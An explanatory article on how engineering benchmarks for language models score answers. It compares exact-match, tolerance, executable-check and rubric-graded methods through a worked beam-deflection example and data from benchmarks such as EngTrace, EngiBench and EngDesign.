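# Exact-match and rubric-graded scoring in engineering benchmarks for language models, and how to compare their results

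## How an engineering benchmark turns an answer into a score

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of tasks and a procedure for scoring a model's answers. Engineering benchmarks take their tasks from work such as sizing beams, tuning controllers, reading floor plans and checking designs against building codes. Companies use the scores to choose between models, and researchers use them to find what models cannot yet do.

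Two benchmarks can test much the same skill and still report results that are hard to compare, because their makers score answers differently. Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* that scoring in engineering benchmarks ranges from exact match to grading against a rubric (a written list of criteria), and that this "complicates fair cross-benchmark comparisons". They added that loose output formats make results sensitive to superficial formatting and to how a rater reads the criteria, and that benchmarks rarely control for the kind of task or its difficulty. They did not measure how much the scoring method affects results. Their own benchmark, ERI, uses another scale, from 1 to 5.

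### From item to benchmark score

Take a single item, meaning one question or task in a benchmark. A steel beam is simply supported: it rests on a support at each end and can rotate freely there. It spans 6 m and carries a uniform load of 10 kN/m. The steel's stiffness E is 200 GPa, and the second moment of area I, which measures how well the shape of the cross-section resists bending, is 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ m⁴. How far does the beam sag at midspan? The textbook formula, with w for the load and L for the span, gives

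δ = 5wL⁴ / 384EI = (5 × 10,000 × 6⁴) / (384 × 200 × 10⁹ × 8.0 × 10⁻⁵) = 0.01055 m.

The reference answer, which the benchmark's makers hold to be correct, is therefore 10.55 mm. Getting from this item to a published score involves obtaining a response, extracting an answer from it, scoring the item and calculating a benchmark score, and someone has to make a choice at each step.

The first step is wording the question. Its author can supply the formula or withhold it, specify the unit and number of significant figures, or offer four options. *AECBench* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese-language benchmark for architecture, engineering and construction, showed each model one worked example per task to make the output format clear. *EngiBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave its models no examples.

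The model then answers the questions, and its settings can affect the score. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on problems generated from 150 templates written in code. With the same questions and scoring, changing GPT-5.4 mini from its provider's default to a medium level of reasoning effort raised its final-answer accuracy by 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The response is usually a page of text, and a program has to find the answer in it. Some benchmarks avoid this search by fixing the format in advance. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues) required a template with one field for the reasoning and another for the finished design. *TPS-CalcBench* (Zheng, Qiao and Huang, 2026), a benchmark of hand calculations for the heat shields of hypersonic vehicles, accepted free text. A program searched each response for common phrasings, and a small language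 model looked for the answer where that failed. People resolved the remaining failures where they could, and responses they could not resolve were excluded from the count.

Gull and colleagues instead scored unreadable answers 0, because they considered stating an answer within the output limit part of the task. Only 263 of their 24,750 responses were unreadable, but 99 of those came from one model, GLM-5.3, all empty because the model had hit the output limit. GLM-5.3 ranked seventh, with an accuracy of 0.950. If they had dropped the empty responses, as Zheng and colleagues would have, its accuracy would have been about 0.994, level with the leaders. Either policy is defensible, but readers cannot tell from the final score alone which one a benchmark used.

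Next, the scoring rule turns each response to an item into a number, and the aggregation rule, a formula, combines these item scores into one benchmark score. The choice of formula often matters. In the EngTrace results, GPT-5.4 mini and Muse Glimmer 30B have the same mean accuracy, 0.969. But each template yields fifteen versions of its problem, and if a template counts only when the model solves all fifteen, GPT-5.4 mini scores 0.720 and Muse Glimmer scores 0.807.

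Even a plain average can be hard to reconstruct. *AECV-Bench* (Kondratenko, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) tests how accurately models count doors, windows, bedrooms and toilets on floor plans, and reports a mean accuracy across the four classes. For Gemini 3 Pro the four accuracies are 0.39, 0.34, 0.89 and 0.82, which average 0.61, but the reported mean is 0.51. The reported mean is lower than the average of the four for all ten models. The prompt also has a rule for counting enclosed spaces, so the likeliest explanation, though only a guess, is that the mean includes a fifth count that was left out of the table. Anyone comparing the 0.51 with a figure from another benchmark would first need to find out what it includes.

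### Four kinds of scoring rule

Exact match scores a response as right only if its final answer equals the reference answer, after any stated format clean-up. It suits answers that are labels, clause numbers, counts or one of several options, such as which building code a provision comes from or what scale a title block shows. It needs no judgment and costs almost nothing to run, but it gives a near miss the same score as a wild guess. Gemini 3 Pro got the exact number of doors on 39% of Kondratenko and colleagues' floor plans, yet its door counts were off by only 15% on average. The average error may be more useful for a rough cost estimate, and the exact-match rate for a door schedule.

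A looser relative of exact match is a script that looks for particular keywords or fields in the output. Most tasks in *AEC-Bench* (2026) work this way. Nomic, the company that released it, describes 196 tasks for AI agents in construction coordination. The benchmark's makers concede that such checks may miss what an engineer would call correct or practically relevant. (AEC-Bench, AECBench and AECV-Bench are three separate benchmarks, and it is easy to attach a score to the wrong one.)

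Tolerance match counts a numerical answer as correct if it lies within a stated distance of the reference value. This suits calculations such as the beam, where two competent engineers may round differently. Zhou and colleagues allow 2% either way, while other benchmark developers set a different tolerance or give partial credit based on bands of error.

An executable check scores a response by running it, for example in a simulator, a solver or a test suite. It suits design work, where there is no single right answer to compare with. Guo and colleagues give the example of controlling the temperature of a stirred tank, for which infinitely many controllers meet the requirements. In their benchmark, EngDesign, a script extracts the design parameters or code from the response, simulates the design and awards points for each requirement it meets. Every task also comes with one validated reference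 design, which shows that the task can be done. The drawback is the infrastructure needed to run the checks. Of the 101 tasks, 34 need specialist software such as MATLAB or Cadence.

In rubric grading, a judge awards points or levels against written criteria. "Judge" here always means a language model that scores responses. Benchmark makers use rubric grading when the answer is an argument or a document, such as a design proposal, a fault diagnosis, or a choice between competing objectives. Liang and colleagues had models write documents of about 2,000 words and asked domain experts to write the criteria. For one report on seismic design parameters, the rubric splits the work into five steps and gives partial credit for each. The experts write each rubric once and don't have to grade every response themselves.

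Zhou and colleagues divide evaluation a little differently, into reference-based, task-oriented, preference-based and rubric-based methods. Exact match and tolerance match are reference-based, and an executable check is task-oriented. None of the benchmarks discussed here uses preference-based scoring, where a judge picks the better of two responses.

The type of scoring rule and the means of applying it, such as a script, a language model or a person, are separate choices, but published descriptions tend to blur them. EngiBench allows a 2% tolerance, which two language models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, apply when they compare each answer with the reference. A person decides when they disagree. The models are also instructed to consider whether the mathematical reasoning is sound, which a numerical comparison would ignore. In the second half of AECV-Bench, a judge receives the question,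 the reference answer and the model's answer, without the drawing or a graded rubric, and returns 0 or 1. A benchmark can therefore use a judge and still score answers only as right or wrong, without rubric grading.

The table gives the main scoring rules of seven benchmarks. Where a benchmark has two separate scores, each has its own row.

| Benchmark | Answer type | Items | Scoring rule | Reported scale |
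|---|---|---|---|---|
| AECBench, Liang and colleagues | Options, labels, extracted or corrected text, grades for documents, long documents | 4,800 questions in 23 tasks | Exact match for options; F-scores, which weigh misses against false finds, for labels and most text tasks; rank correlation with experts for grades; rubric and judge for long documents | 0–100 for every task |
| AECV-Bench, floor plans, Kondratenko and colleagues | Counts | 120 plans | Exact match; percentage error | Accuracy 0–1; error in % |
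| AECV-Bench, drawing questions | Short answers | 192 questions | Judge with reference answer; human review of unclear cases | Accuracy 0–1 |
| EngDesign, Guo and colleagues | Design parameters or code | 101 tasks with 473 gradable parts | Executable check | Pass rate in %; score 0–100 |
| EngiBench, Levels 1 and 2, Zhou and colleagues | One definite answer, often a number | 1,760 problems across all three levels | Match to the reference, within 2% for numbers; two language models compare | Accuracy in % |
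| EngiBench, Level 3 | Open-ended modelling | 43 of the 1,760 | Rubric; average of two judges, with human calibration | 0–10 |
| ERI, Naser and colleagues | Free text | 57,750 records, about a tenth of them scored | Five-level rubric with reference answer; average of three judges | 1–5 |
| EngTrace, final answer, Gull and colleagues | Mostly numbers | 2,250 problems from 150 templates | Tolerance match; half credit if only some of the values match | 0–1 |
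| EngTrace, derivation | Worked solution | The same 2,250 | Share of the reference solution's intermediate values that appear; judge for unmatched ones | 0–1 |
| TPS-CalcBench, outcome, Zheng and colleagues | Numbers with units | 420 problems | Tolerance match in four bands | 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 or 0 per value |
| TPS-CalcBench, process | Worked solution | The same 420 | Eight-part rubric; one judge | 0–100 |

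Three other benchmarks are often mentioned alongside these. Naser and colleagues describe BuildingQA as a test of retrieval and relational reasoning over structured data about buildings. They also report that on SoM-1K, a set of strength-of-materials problems with diagrams, models could do better with an expert's written description of the figure than with the figure itself. SuperGPQA covers 285 graduate disciplines, including engineering. Zhou and colleagues group it with benchmarks that are mostly multiple-choice, and Gull and colleagues note that it scores only the final answer. EngiBench takes some of its Level 1 and Level 2 problems from SuperGPQA, so the same question may be scored by option match in SuperGPQA and with a 2% tolerance in EngiBench.

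The numbers in the item-count column are not directly comparable. ERI's 57,750 is the number of records that Naser and colleagues generated. Their three judges made 115,962 judgments on seven models, which works out to 5,522 items per model. EngTrace's 2,250 problems come from only 150 templates, and Gull and colleagues do their statistics on the templates because the fifteen versions of each problem are not independent tests.

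The column of scales is worse, because numbers that look alike can have different meanings within a single benchmark. DeepSeek-R1 has three scores just above 50 in AECBench. On design decisions that depend on tables in building codes it got 53.94, which is the percentage of four-option questions it answered correctly; guessing would give about 25. On grading architectural documents it got 53.2. That is Kendall's tau, a measure of how far two rankings agree, multiplied by 100, and there guessing would give about 0. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.532 means that the model and the human experts put about 77% of all pairs of documents in the same order. On writing tender review reports it got 51.11, which is a rubric score, and the judge that awarded it was DeepSeek-R1 itself. (Liang and colleagues had chosen it because its grades agreed best with the experts'. They mark these scores with an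 asterisk and report that any bias towards its own work was marginal.)

Liang and colleagues put all of this on a scale from 0 to 100 to give a unified view, and conclude from it that models get worse as tasks move from recalling facts to producing documents. Some of that decline is surely real, but they concede that the change in question format and metric adds to it, and their design doesn't let them measure by how much.

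Rescaling rubric scores to percentages does not remove the difficulty either, because the result is still not the percentage of questions answered correctly. It also depends on the method used. ERI scores range from 1 to 5, so GPT-5's mean of 4.48 represents 3.48 of the 4 points available, or 87%. Dividing 4.48 by 5 instead gives 90%. The gap is larger for a weaker model. Llama 3.1 8B, with a mean of 2.96, gets 49% by the first method and 59% by the second.

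### Three responses to the beam problem

Benchmark designers choose different scoring rules because they disagree about what deserves credit. Gull and colleagues argue that grading only the final answer gives too little credit to wrong answers with partly correct work and too much to correct answers with faulty work. Wrong answers from the four weakest models in their test still contained 46% to 59% of the intermediate values in the reference solution. An automatic check flagged at least one faulty line of arithmetic in up to 23.2% of a model's correct answers, and an expert who ruled on 189 of the flags confirmed 171. Zheng and colleagues worry more about correct answers with faulty work, which they call "right answer, wrong reasoning", because an engineer who checks only the number gets no warning.

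The beam makes the disagreement concrete. Suppose three models respond to the item.

Response A states the formula, substitutes the values with consistent units, and gives 10.5 mm. The derivation is sound, and the answer matches the reference value to three significant figures.

Response B uses the same correct formula, and its only error is rounding too early. It calculates wL⁴/EI as 0.81 m, rounds this to 0.8 m, and multiplies by 5/384 to get 10.4 mm.

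Response C gives 10.55 mm, which matches the reference answer to the last digit, but its justification is false. It treats the ends of the beam as clamped, so that they cannot rotate, and presents 5/384 as the coefficient for that case. The correct coefficient for a beam clamped at both ends is 1/384, and such a beam would sag by only 2.11 mm. An engineer who applied C's reasoning to a beam that really was clamped would overestimate its deflection by a factor of five.

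## Checking an answer against a reference value

A program that compares only final answers cannot detect that C's derivation is false. It checks whether the number in the response matches the number in the reference answer. To do this, it must find the answer in a page of text, read it as a number, and allow for other units and other ways of writing the same value. An error at any of these steps can cause the program to reject a right answer or accept a wrong one.

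EngTrace illustrates the whole process well because Gull and colleagues published every rule of its checker and compared the checker's results with engineers' judgments. One of EngTrace's 150 templates draws a mass and two spring stiffnesses at random, puts the springs in series or parallel, calculates the combined stiffness and then the natural frequency, and generates a question and a worked solution. Because the same calculation produces both texts, the benchmark has a reference value for every intermediate quantity as well as for the final answer.

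That helps only if the template is right. An error in a template would recur in all fifteen versions of its problem, and the checker would reject right answers and accept wrong ones. Gull and colleagues asked three experts in each branch of engineering to solve one version of every template by hand before seeing its solution. They also slipped four deliberately faulty templates into each branch's set, and every expert rejected all four. A panel of three language models had earlier passed 147 of the 150 real templates. A majority of the experts rejected 15 of those in the first round, and it took six rounds before all three experts in each branch had approved every template.

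### Finding the answer and reading it

EngTrace's prompt instructs the model to finish with a section headed "Final Answer", and the checker reads the 700 characters after the last such heading. If the heading is missing, the checker looks for an answer marker, then for the last mention of the word "answer". If it finds neither, it takes the last 700 characters of the response.

A program can misgrade a response when that window contains more than one number. Suppose a response to the beam problem gives 10.55 mm and then adds that a clamped beam would sag by only 2.11 mm. A program that takes the last number scores 2.11 and rejects a right answer. A program that accepts a match with any number in the window, as EngTrace's does for most kinds of answer, avoids that mistake, but it can give credit to a model that hedges between two values if either is right. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and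 Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers, cites a finding that answer extraction alone can shift scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, by up to 10 points.

Next, the program has to turn the text into a number. A model may write the same value as "0.01055" or "1.055 × 10⁻²", and it may write a fraction in LaTeX, the typesetting language for formulas. EngTrace's checker reads all of these formats, along with multiples of π and commas between thousands. The program also has to parse the reference answer, and *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), which describes the training of a reasoning model, warns that parsing this answer directly can change the expression.

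The most common failures are much more mundane. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers, mostly from mathematics datasets, without changing their meaning, so any rejection was the checker's mistake. For one of the checkers, the widely used open-source program Math-Verify, spaces and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of failures in the default setting. It could accept an expression but reject the same expression followed by a full stop.

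### Units and equivalent forms

A checker can handle units by reading the unit next to the number and converting the value, but many checkers from mathematics don't. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give "3 hours" and "180 minutes" as an example of equal values that rule-based checkers have trouble matching.

EngTrace's checker ignores the written unit and tries multiplying the number by factors from a fixed list: 10³, 10⁶, 10⁹, 10¹², 100, 60, 3,600 and their inverses. An answer of 0.01055 m matches the reference of 10.55 mm through the factor of 1,000. An answer of 10.55 m also matches, although it is 1,000 times too large and implausible for a beam with a 6 m span. The correct answer of 1.055 cm fails because the list has no factor of 10.

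Gull and colleagues accept this looseness because models often answer in a different unit from the reference, such as kilonewtons instead of newtons. They also ignore plus and minus signs, because engineers differ on whether a downward deflection is positive or negative. As a result, a model can get the direction of a force wrong and still earn full credit.

Some answers are formulas, and then the checker has to test whether two expressions are equivalent. On five EngTrace templates it does so with SymPy, a Python library for algebra. It substitutes a series of sample values for the free variable in both expressions and compares the results, to the precision of the decimals in the reference. Applied to the beam, such a test would find that 5wL⁴/384EI and 0.01302wL⁴/EI are the same formula, which a comparison of the text would miss. On 30 expert readings that had played no part in designing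 the test, it accepted no wrong answer and recognised 84% of the right ones. (Sampling has a blind spot in principle: x and |x| agree at every positive value.)

The checker grades four other templates with formula answers more crudely, by looking only for the right numbers. In one signal-processing problem, the reference answer was cos(15πn/8) and a model answered cos(πn/8), which is the same signal because n takes only whole values. Both experts who read the answer marked it correct, but the checker found one of its three target numbers and gave half credit.

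Whether two answers are equivalent depends on the question. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) gives the example of 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π, which differ in an exact computation but are both acceptable in an applied problem that expects a rounded value of π. Engineering benchmarks mostly contain applied problems, so a checker designed for mathematics may apply the wrong convention.

### How much error to allow

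Let y be the reference value and ŷ the value in the response. Let c be 1 or one of the unit factors, and let u(x) be one unit in the last digit that x displays, so that u(10.5) is 0.1 and u(10.55) is 0.01. EngTrace's checker accepts ŷ if, for at least one c,

|cŷ − y| ≤ max( 0.002|y|, min( c·u(ŷ), 0.01|y| ), u(y) ).

The left-hand side is the error after any change of unit. The right-hand side is the largest of three allowances.

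The term 0.002|y| is a relative tolerance of 0.2%. For the beam it is 0.021 mm, enough to cover small differences from intermediate rounding. Of the rule's constants, Gull and colleagues fitted only 0.002 to data.

The term min(c·u(ŷ), 0.01|y|) allows for rounding in a model's final answer. An answer of 10.5 mm is given to tenths of a millimetre, so it may be off by 0.1 mm. The allowance is capped at 1% of the reference value so that a model cannot gain by rounding coarsely. If the reference value is 10.55 mm, the cap is 0.1055 mm and an answer of 11 mm fails, whereas without the cap it could be off by a whole millimetre and would pass.

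The term u(y) does the same for the reference answer, which is also rounded. It adds nothing for the beam, since 0.01 mm is smaller than the other allowances. But it has no cap, so a reference with few digits allows a wide margin. If the reference is 0.12, any answer from 0.11 to 0.13 passes, which is about 8% either way.

Response A is off by 0.05 mm and its allowance is 0.1 mm, so it passes. Response B has the same allowance but is off by 0.15 mm, so it fails. Response C is exact. The table adds a plain string match and a plain 2% tolerance, and it includes five variants of the same answer. For the beam, the 2% tolerance accepts anything between 10.34 and 10.76 mm.

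| Answer | Error | String match | EngTrace's rule | ±2%, units converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10.5 mm | 0.5% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| B: 10.4 mm | 1.4% | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| C: 10.55 mm, false derivation | 0 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 10.50 mm | 0.5% | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 11 mm | 4.3% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 0.01055 m | 0 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 1.055 cm | 0 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 10.55 m | Factor of 1,000 | Fail | Pass | Fail |

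String match accepts only C, the one response with wrong reasoning. EngTrace's rule accepts A and C, and the 2% tolerance accepts all three. The same three responses therefore score 33%, 67% or 100%, depending on the rule.

The rows for 10.50 mm and 10.5 mm differ, even though the two numbers are equal. The extra zero implies a precision that the answer doesn't have, and an engineer might object to it. But treating the answers differently also subjects a model that habitually prints two decimals to a stricter test than one that rounds to three significant figures.

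Most accepted answers are well within these limits. Of the 22,635 numerical answers that Gull and colleagues' checker accepted, 93.1% were within 0.2% of the reference, 6.5% were between 0.2% and 1% away, and 0.4% were further away. So about one in fourteen was accepted only because of the allowances for rounding, and some of those decisions are debatable. In one queueing problem, the unrounded answer was 3.4475 minutes and the reference was 3.45. The checker accepted a model's answer of 3.44, which is one unit off in the last digit, but both experts marked it wrong because 3.4475 does not round to 3.44.

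A relative tolerance is also a poor fit for counts. If a job needs 12,000 bolts, 12,001 is a wrong count but an error of less than 0.01%. Xin tested a checker with a relative tolerance of 0.01% on answers that were off by one. It rejected every such answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the reference was 10,000 or more. The same thing happens in engineering tasks. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), an audit of 1,200 cases found three wrong outputs that the checker had accepted, and two of them were circuit values one unit off but inside the tolerance. (The checker also rejected six right outputs, all of them surfaces that a different mesh described equally well.)

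EngTrace makes an exception for 17 templates in which the question prescribes the rounding, for instance an order quantity in whole units. For these, the checker accepts only the exact digits.

### Several parts, or no answer at all

When a question asks for several quantities, EngTrace gives a score of 1 if every target value matches, 0.5 if only some do, and 0 if none does. A model that gets nine of ten parts right therefore scores the same as a model that gets only one right.

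The checker does not match values to their names. If a beam's support reactions are 20 kN on the left and 40 kN on the right, a model that swaps them still gets full credit. For an array of numbers, the checker compares only the last one. Six templates also ask for a label, such as which reactant runs out first, but the checker does not check it. These gaps can let wrong answers pass, and the checker can also reject a correct answer. In one array problem, the last number in the model's list was an index, and the checker compared that number.

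To test the checker, Gull and colleagues collected 300 responses from five models outside their main test, and three experts in the relevant branch of engineering labelled each final answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or missing. The checker matched the experts' label on 93.0% of the responses, or 98.6% if the 19 that the experts called partly correct are left out. It agreed with them on all 60 responses to questions with a single numerical answer, but on only 80% of the 80 responses to multipart questions. Most of the multipart disagreements came from one template, whose reference line gave only the last of the results that the question asked for.

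The 0.930 agreement is biased downward because the sample was harder than the full benchmark (only 3 of its 15 templates asked for a single number, against 89 of 150), and upward because the study also helped to choose the checker's settings. When Gull and colleagues fitted the relative tolerance on one half of the responses and tested it on the other, agreement was 0.915; with the halves swapped, it was 0.939. They then asked experts to review some verdicts on the models in the main test, with two experts reading each verdict. The experts confirmed "correct" verdicts in 160 of 166 readings and "incorrect" verdicts in 75 of 86. They confirmed half-credit verdicts least often, judging the answer fully correct in 18 of 36 readings and incorrect in 9.

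A language model used as an answer checker can misjudge an empty response, though a program handles this case easily. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) reports a test of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, as an answer checker on constructed cases. It handled notation variants and off-by-one integers without error and was right on 99.1% of the cases built from MATH problems. All three of its mistakes across two sets of problems were among the 60 empty answers. A simple rule that marks empty answers wrong before they reach a model removes the problem.

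### Multiple choice and the guessing floor

A multiple-choice answer is a letter, so checking it requires no unit conversion or tolerance. Extraction can still fail. *General-Reasoner* (2025) notes that a rule-based checker may reject a correct answer if the model writes out the option's text instead of its letter.

The larger difficulty is guessing. With k options, a model that knows nothing scores 1/k on average, which is 25% for four options and 10% for ten. If a model knows a share p of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, its expected score is

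s = p + (1 − p)/k, so p = (s − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

The formula lowers DeepSeek-R1's score on AECBench's building-code tables from 53.94% to 38.6%. Even this may be too high, because a model that can rule out two of the four options guesses right half the time. Small tests are also noisy. On 100 four-option questions, blind guessing averages 25% with a standard deviation of 4.3 points, so a score of 30% is weak evidence that a model did more than guess.

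Multiple-choice options also hide numerical error. Suppose the beam question offered 2.11, 10.55, 21.1 and 42.2 mm. Response B's calculation gives 10.4 mm, so the model would pick 10.55 mm. Any result between about 6.3 and 15.8 mm is closest to that correct option, which gives the item an unintended tolerance of about 40% below the correct value and 50% above it. Free numerical answers can almost never be guessed correctly, so a score of 60% on them usually reflects more knowledge than 60% on four-option questions.

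### When a language model does the matching

EngiBench reports accuracy on its closed questions as a percentage, like any exact-match benchmark, but calculates it from the "True" or "False" verdicts of its two judges, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under Zhou and colleagues' published prompt, the judge should accept a matching number even if the unit is missing when a problem centres on calculation. If the problem is conceptual or about units, the answer must include the right unit. The 2% tolerance applies to "complex calculations", which the prompt does not define.

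The prompt therefore leaves the judge to decide several things that EngTrace's inequality fixes in advance. For example, the judge must decide whether the beam problem, which takes one formula, is a complex calculation. If it is, B passes with its error of 1.4%; otherwise B may not pass. A judge that saw the derivations and followed the prompt's instruction about sound reasoning would pass A, probably pass B, and fail C, which is the reverse of the string-match results.

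The judges were rarely wrong. Zhou and colleagues checked their verdicts by hand on 300 randomly chosen problems and found that GPT-4.1 was right on 98.67% (four mistakes) and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 98.33% (five mistakes). The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4.1 runs from about 96.6% to 99.5%. Because people settle disagreements between the judges, a mistake goes uncorrected only if both judges make it, which could have happened at most four times in this sample. The totals do not show whether the judges tended to accept wrong answers or reject right ones. Both judges were also among the models being tested.

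Judge models thus sometimes decide whether an answer counts as an "exact match". This doesn't necessarily make the score worse, but anyone who wants to reproduce it needs the prompt and the exact judge models. Readers who assume that a program compared the numbers will misjudge where the errors come from.

### How often automatic checkers are wrong

Nearly all the measurements of checker accuracy come from mathematics, where developers use the same checkers to score benchmarks and to reward models during training. Rule-based checkers there reject right answers far more often than they accept wrong ones. Huang and colleagues tested three of them on answers to 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but they rejected 14% of right answers on average, and 22% on the hardest dataset. On general-science questions, one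 checker accepted only 47% of the right answers. GPT-4o labelled the answers as right or wrong for these comparisons, and its labels agreed closely with human ones on a sample of 1,000.

Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers rejected more correct answers from stronger models. Only the stronger models solve the harder problems, which tend to have longer answers that the rules handle badly. A benchmark with such a checker would therefore understate the lead of the best models.

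The choice of checker and its settings can strongly affect whether a correct answer is accepted. The four checkers in Xin's audit accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of correct rewritten answers. Two of the four were the same library, Math-Verify, in different configurations, and they disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. Models do not produce every rewriting equally often, so these percentages are not error rates for real responses. They do show that naming Math-Verify without its configuration is too vague a description of a scoring rule.

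Published error rates are easy to confuse. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct. The share of rejections that are mistakes can be high even if the checker rejects few of the correct answers. For example, if a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, a checker that rejects a tenth of the correct answers and all the wrong ones rejects 28 responses. Eight of those are correct, so 29% of its rejections are mistakes.

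Language models recognise more correct answers written in unusual forms than rule-based checkers do. *General-Reasoner* compares two checkers on 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. A rule-based checker accepted 22.2% of them, and a model trained for the job accepted 78.7%. The model's advantage was especially clear in physics and engineering, where answers take more varied forms. Some of the 50,000 answers were presumably wrong, since only a model had judged them correct. Zhao and colleagues report average accuracies on four test sets made for checkers: 57.4% for exact match, 65.8% for Math-Verify, 84% to 93% for models trained as checkers, and 91.0% for GPT-5.4 mini with an ordinary prompt.

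A checker's accuracy on such sets depends on the mix of right and wrong answers in them. Exact match is 70.8% accurate on a set labelled "hard" but only 50.6% accurate on its ordinary counterpart. The most likely reason is that more of the answers in the hard set are wrong, and a checker that rejects nearly everything judges those correctly even if it can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

Language models accept wrong answers more often than rule-based checkers do. A study cited by Gupta and Joshi compared the two on MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems. The rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

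Combining rules with a model works better than using either alone. Huang and colleagues applied rules first and had a model check only the answers that the rules rejected. This raised the share of right answers accepted by about 3 percentage points, while more than 98% of accepted answers were correct. Zhao and colleagues let rules accept or reject the answers that the rules covered and sent the rest to GPT-5.4 mini. Their system reached 93.1%, compared with 91.3% for the same model with their prompt alone, and needed about a third fewer model calls.

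A checker that accepts a third of wrong answers is hard to reconcile with EngiBench's judges, which made four or five mistakes in 300. The two tests used different models, prompts and answers, and the comparison also depends on how many of the 300 answers were wrong. Neither figure carries over to a new benchmark. If a benchmark has single numerical answers in a fixed unit, EngTrace's 60 out of 60 suggests that a carefully written rule is enough. If answers come in many forms, the benchmark's makers need to check a few hundred of their own verdicts by hand and count wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers separately.

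## Scoring a design by simulation or tests

The beam question has a reference answer because it asks for one quantity. If it asked for a beam that sags by less than 10 mm, too many cross-sections would qualify to list them all as reference answers. An executable check tests the design itself. The benchmark's makers turn each requirement into a measurable limit, and a script runs the response in a simulator, a solver or a test suite and compares the measured results with the limits. The response may be a few parameters, a circuit description or a program. In *EngiWorld* (2026), AI agents work in engineering software and submit files such as CAD models and simulation results. Programs written for each field then check these files against the requirements.

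### One controller, five limits

In EngDesign's stirred-tank task, the controller holds the temperature steady by adjusting a steam valve. Guo and colleagues set four limits. The gain margin must be at least 7 dB and the phase margin at least 60°. These margins measure how much extra amplification or lag the control loop can take before it becomes unstable. When the set temperature changes, the tank's temperature may overshoot by at most 10% and must settle within 150 seconds.

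The language model first has to estimate the tank's time constant and delay. The tank's measured response reaches 28.3% of its final value at 23 s and 63.2% at 36 s. For a first-order system with a delay, this gives a time constant of 1.5 × (36 − 23) = 19.5 s and a delay of 36 − 19.5 = 16.5 s. Suppose one language model then proposes a PI controller, which responds to the current error and the accumulated error, with a gain of 0.3 and an integral time of 19.5 s. Another proposes the same controller with a gain of 0.5. The table adds stability as a fifth limit and counts the tank as settled once it stays within 2% of the target.

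| Limit | Required | Gain 0.3 | Gain 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Stable | Stable | Stable |
| Gain margin | At least 7 dB | 15.8 dB | 11.4 dB |
| Phase margin | At least 60° | 75° | 66° |
| Overshoot | At most 10% | None | Under 1% |
| Settling time | At most 150 s | 197 s | 80 s |

The second controller meets every limit, and so would one with a gain of 0.45. The first settles too slowly, so it meets only four of the five limits and scores 0 under an all-or-nothing rule. A partial-credit script that gives 20 points for stability, 15 for each margin, 20 for overshoot and 30 for settling time would give the first controller 70. With equal weights, the controller would score 80. With the original weights and credit for near misses, here 150/197 of the settling-time points, it would score 93.

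These weights are invented, but Guo and colleagues give one example of their own, in which a stable controller that meets only part of the performance requirements gets 20 points out of 100. Partial credit separates a design that needs one number changed from a useless one. But it also lets points for easy limits make up for failing an essential one. If a client needs the tank to settle in 150 seconds, a controller that takes longer is unusable even if it scores 70%.

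### EngDesign's tasks and results

More than 40 contributors, mainly graduate students and researchers, proposed 186 tasks for EngDesign. Each proposal included a description, a scoring rubric, a script and a reference design. A language model, o4-mini, flagged descriptions that lacked information. Reviewers then checked that the script ran and handled common edge cases, that the rubric gave partial credit, and that the reference design met every requirement. Faculty experts in each field reviewed the proposals again. Guo and colleagues kept 101 tasks: 18 each in control and signal processing, 17 in digital hardware, 13 in structures, 10 in robotics, 8 in operating systems, 7 in mechanical systems, and 5 each in computer architecture and analog circuits.

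For every response, the script returns a pass or fail, a score out of 100 and a log. Each model tried each task three times, except that the two DeepSeek models can't read images, so they tried only the tasks without images.

| Model | Pass rate (%) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| o4-mini, high effort | 34.0 | 49.9 |
| o3, high effort | 33.6 | 49.5 |
| o4-mini | 31.6 | 47.3 |
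| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 48.3 |
| o1 | 29.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.5 | 44.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.6 | 41.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 20.1 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.9 | 36.0 |
| GPT-4o | 15.7 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 33.6 |

Partial credit narrows the gaps. The pass rate of o3 is 2.2 times GPT-4o's, but its score is only 1.3 times as high. On the analog circuits no model passed a single task, yet average scores there ran from 7 to 31. The order at the top also changes, with o3 first on passes and third on score, though this means little. The top three pass rates lie within 0.8 points of each other, and with only 101 tasks the sampling error on each is up to 4.7 points. (The list of model versions also gives gemini-1.5-pro as the model behind the Gemini 2.0 Flash row, so that result may belong to an older model.)

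Repeated attempts matter more. Of the tasks o3 passed at least once in three tries, it passed 61% all three times; for Gemini 2.0 Flash the figure was 20%. When Guo and colleagues showed models their previous design with its score and log and asked for a better one, o3 reached a pass rate of almost 60% on a subset of 71 tasks after ten rounds. Pass rates with and without feedback therefore measure different things, even if the limits are identical.

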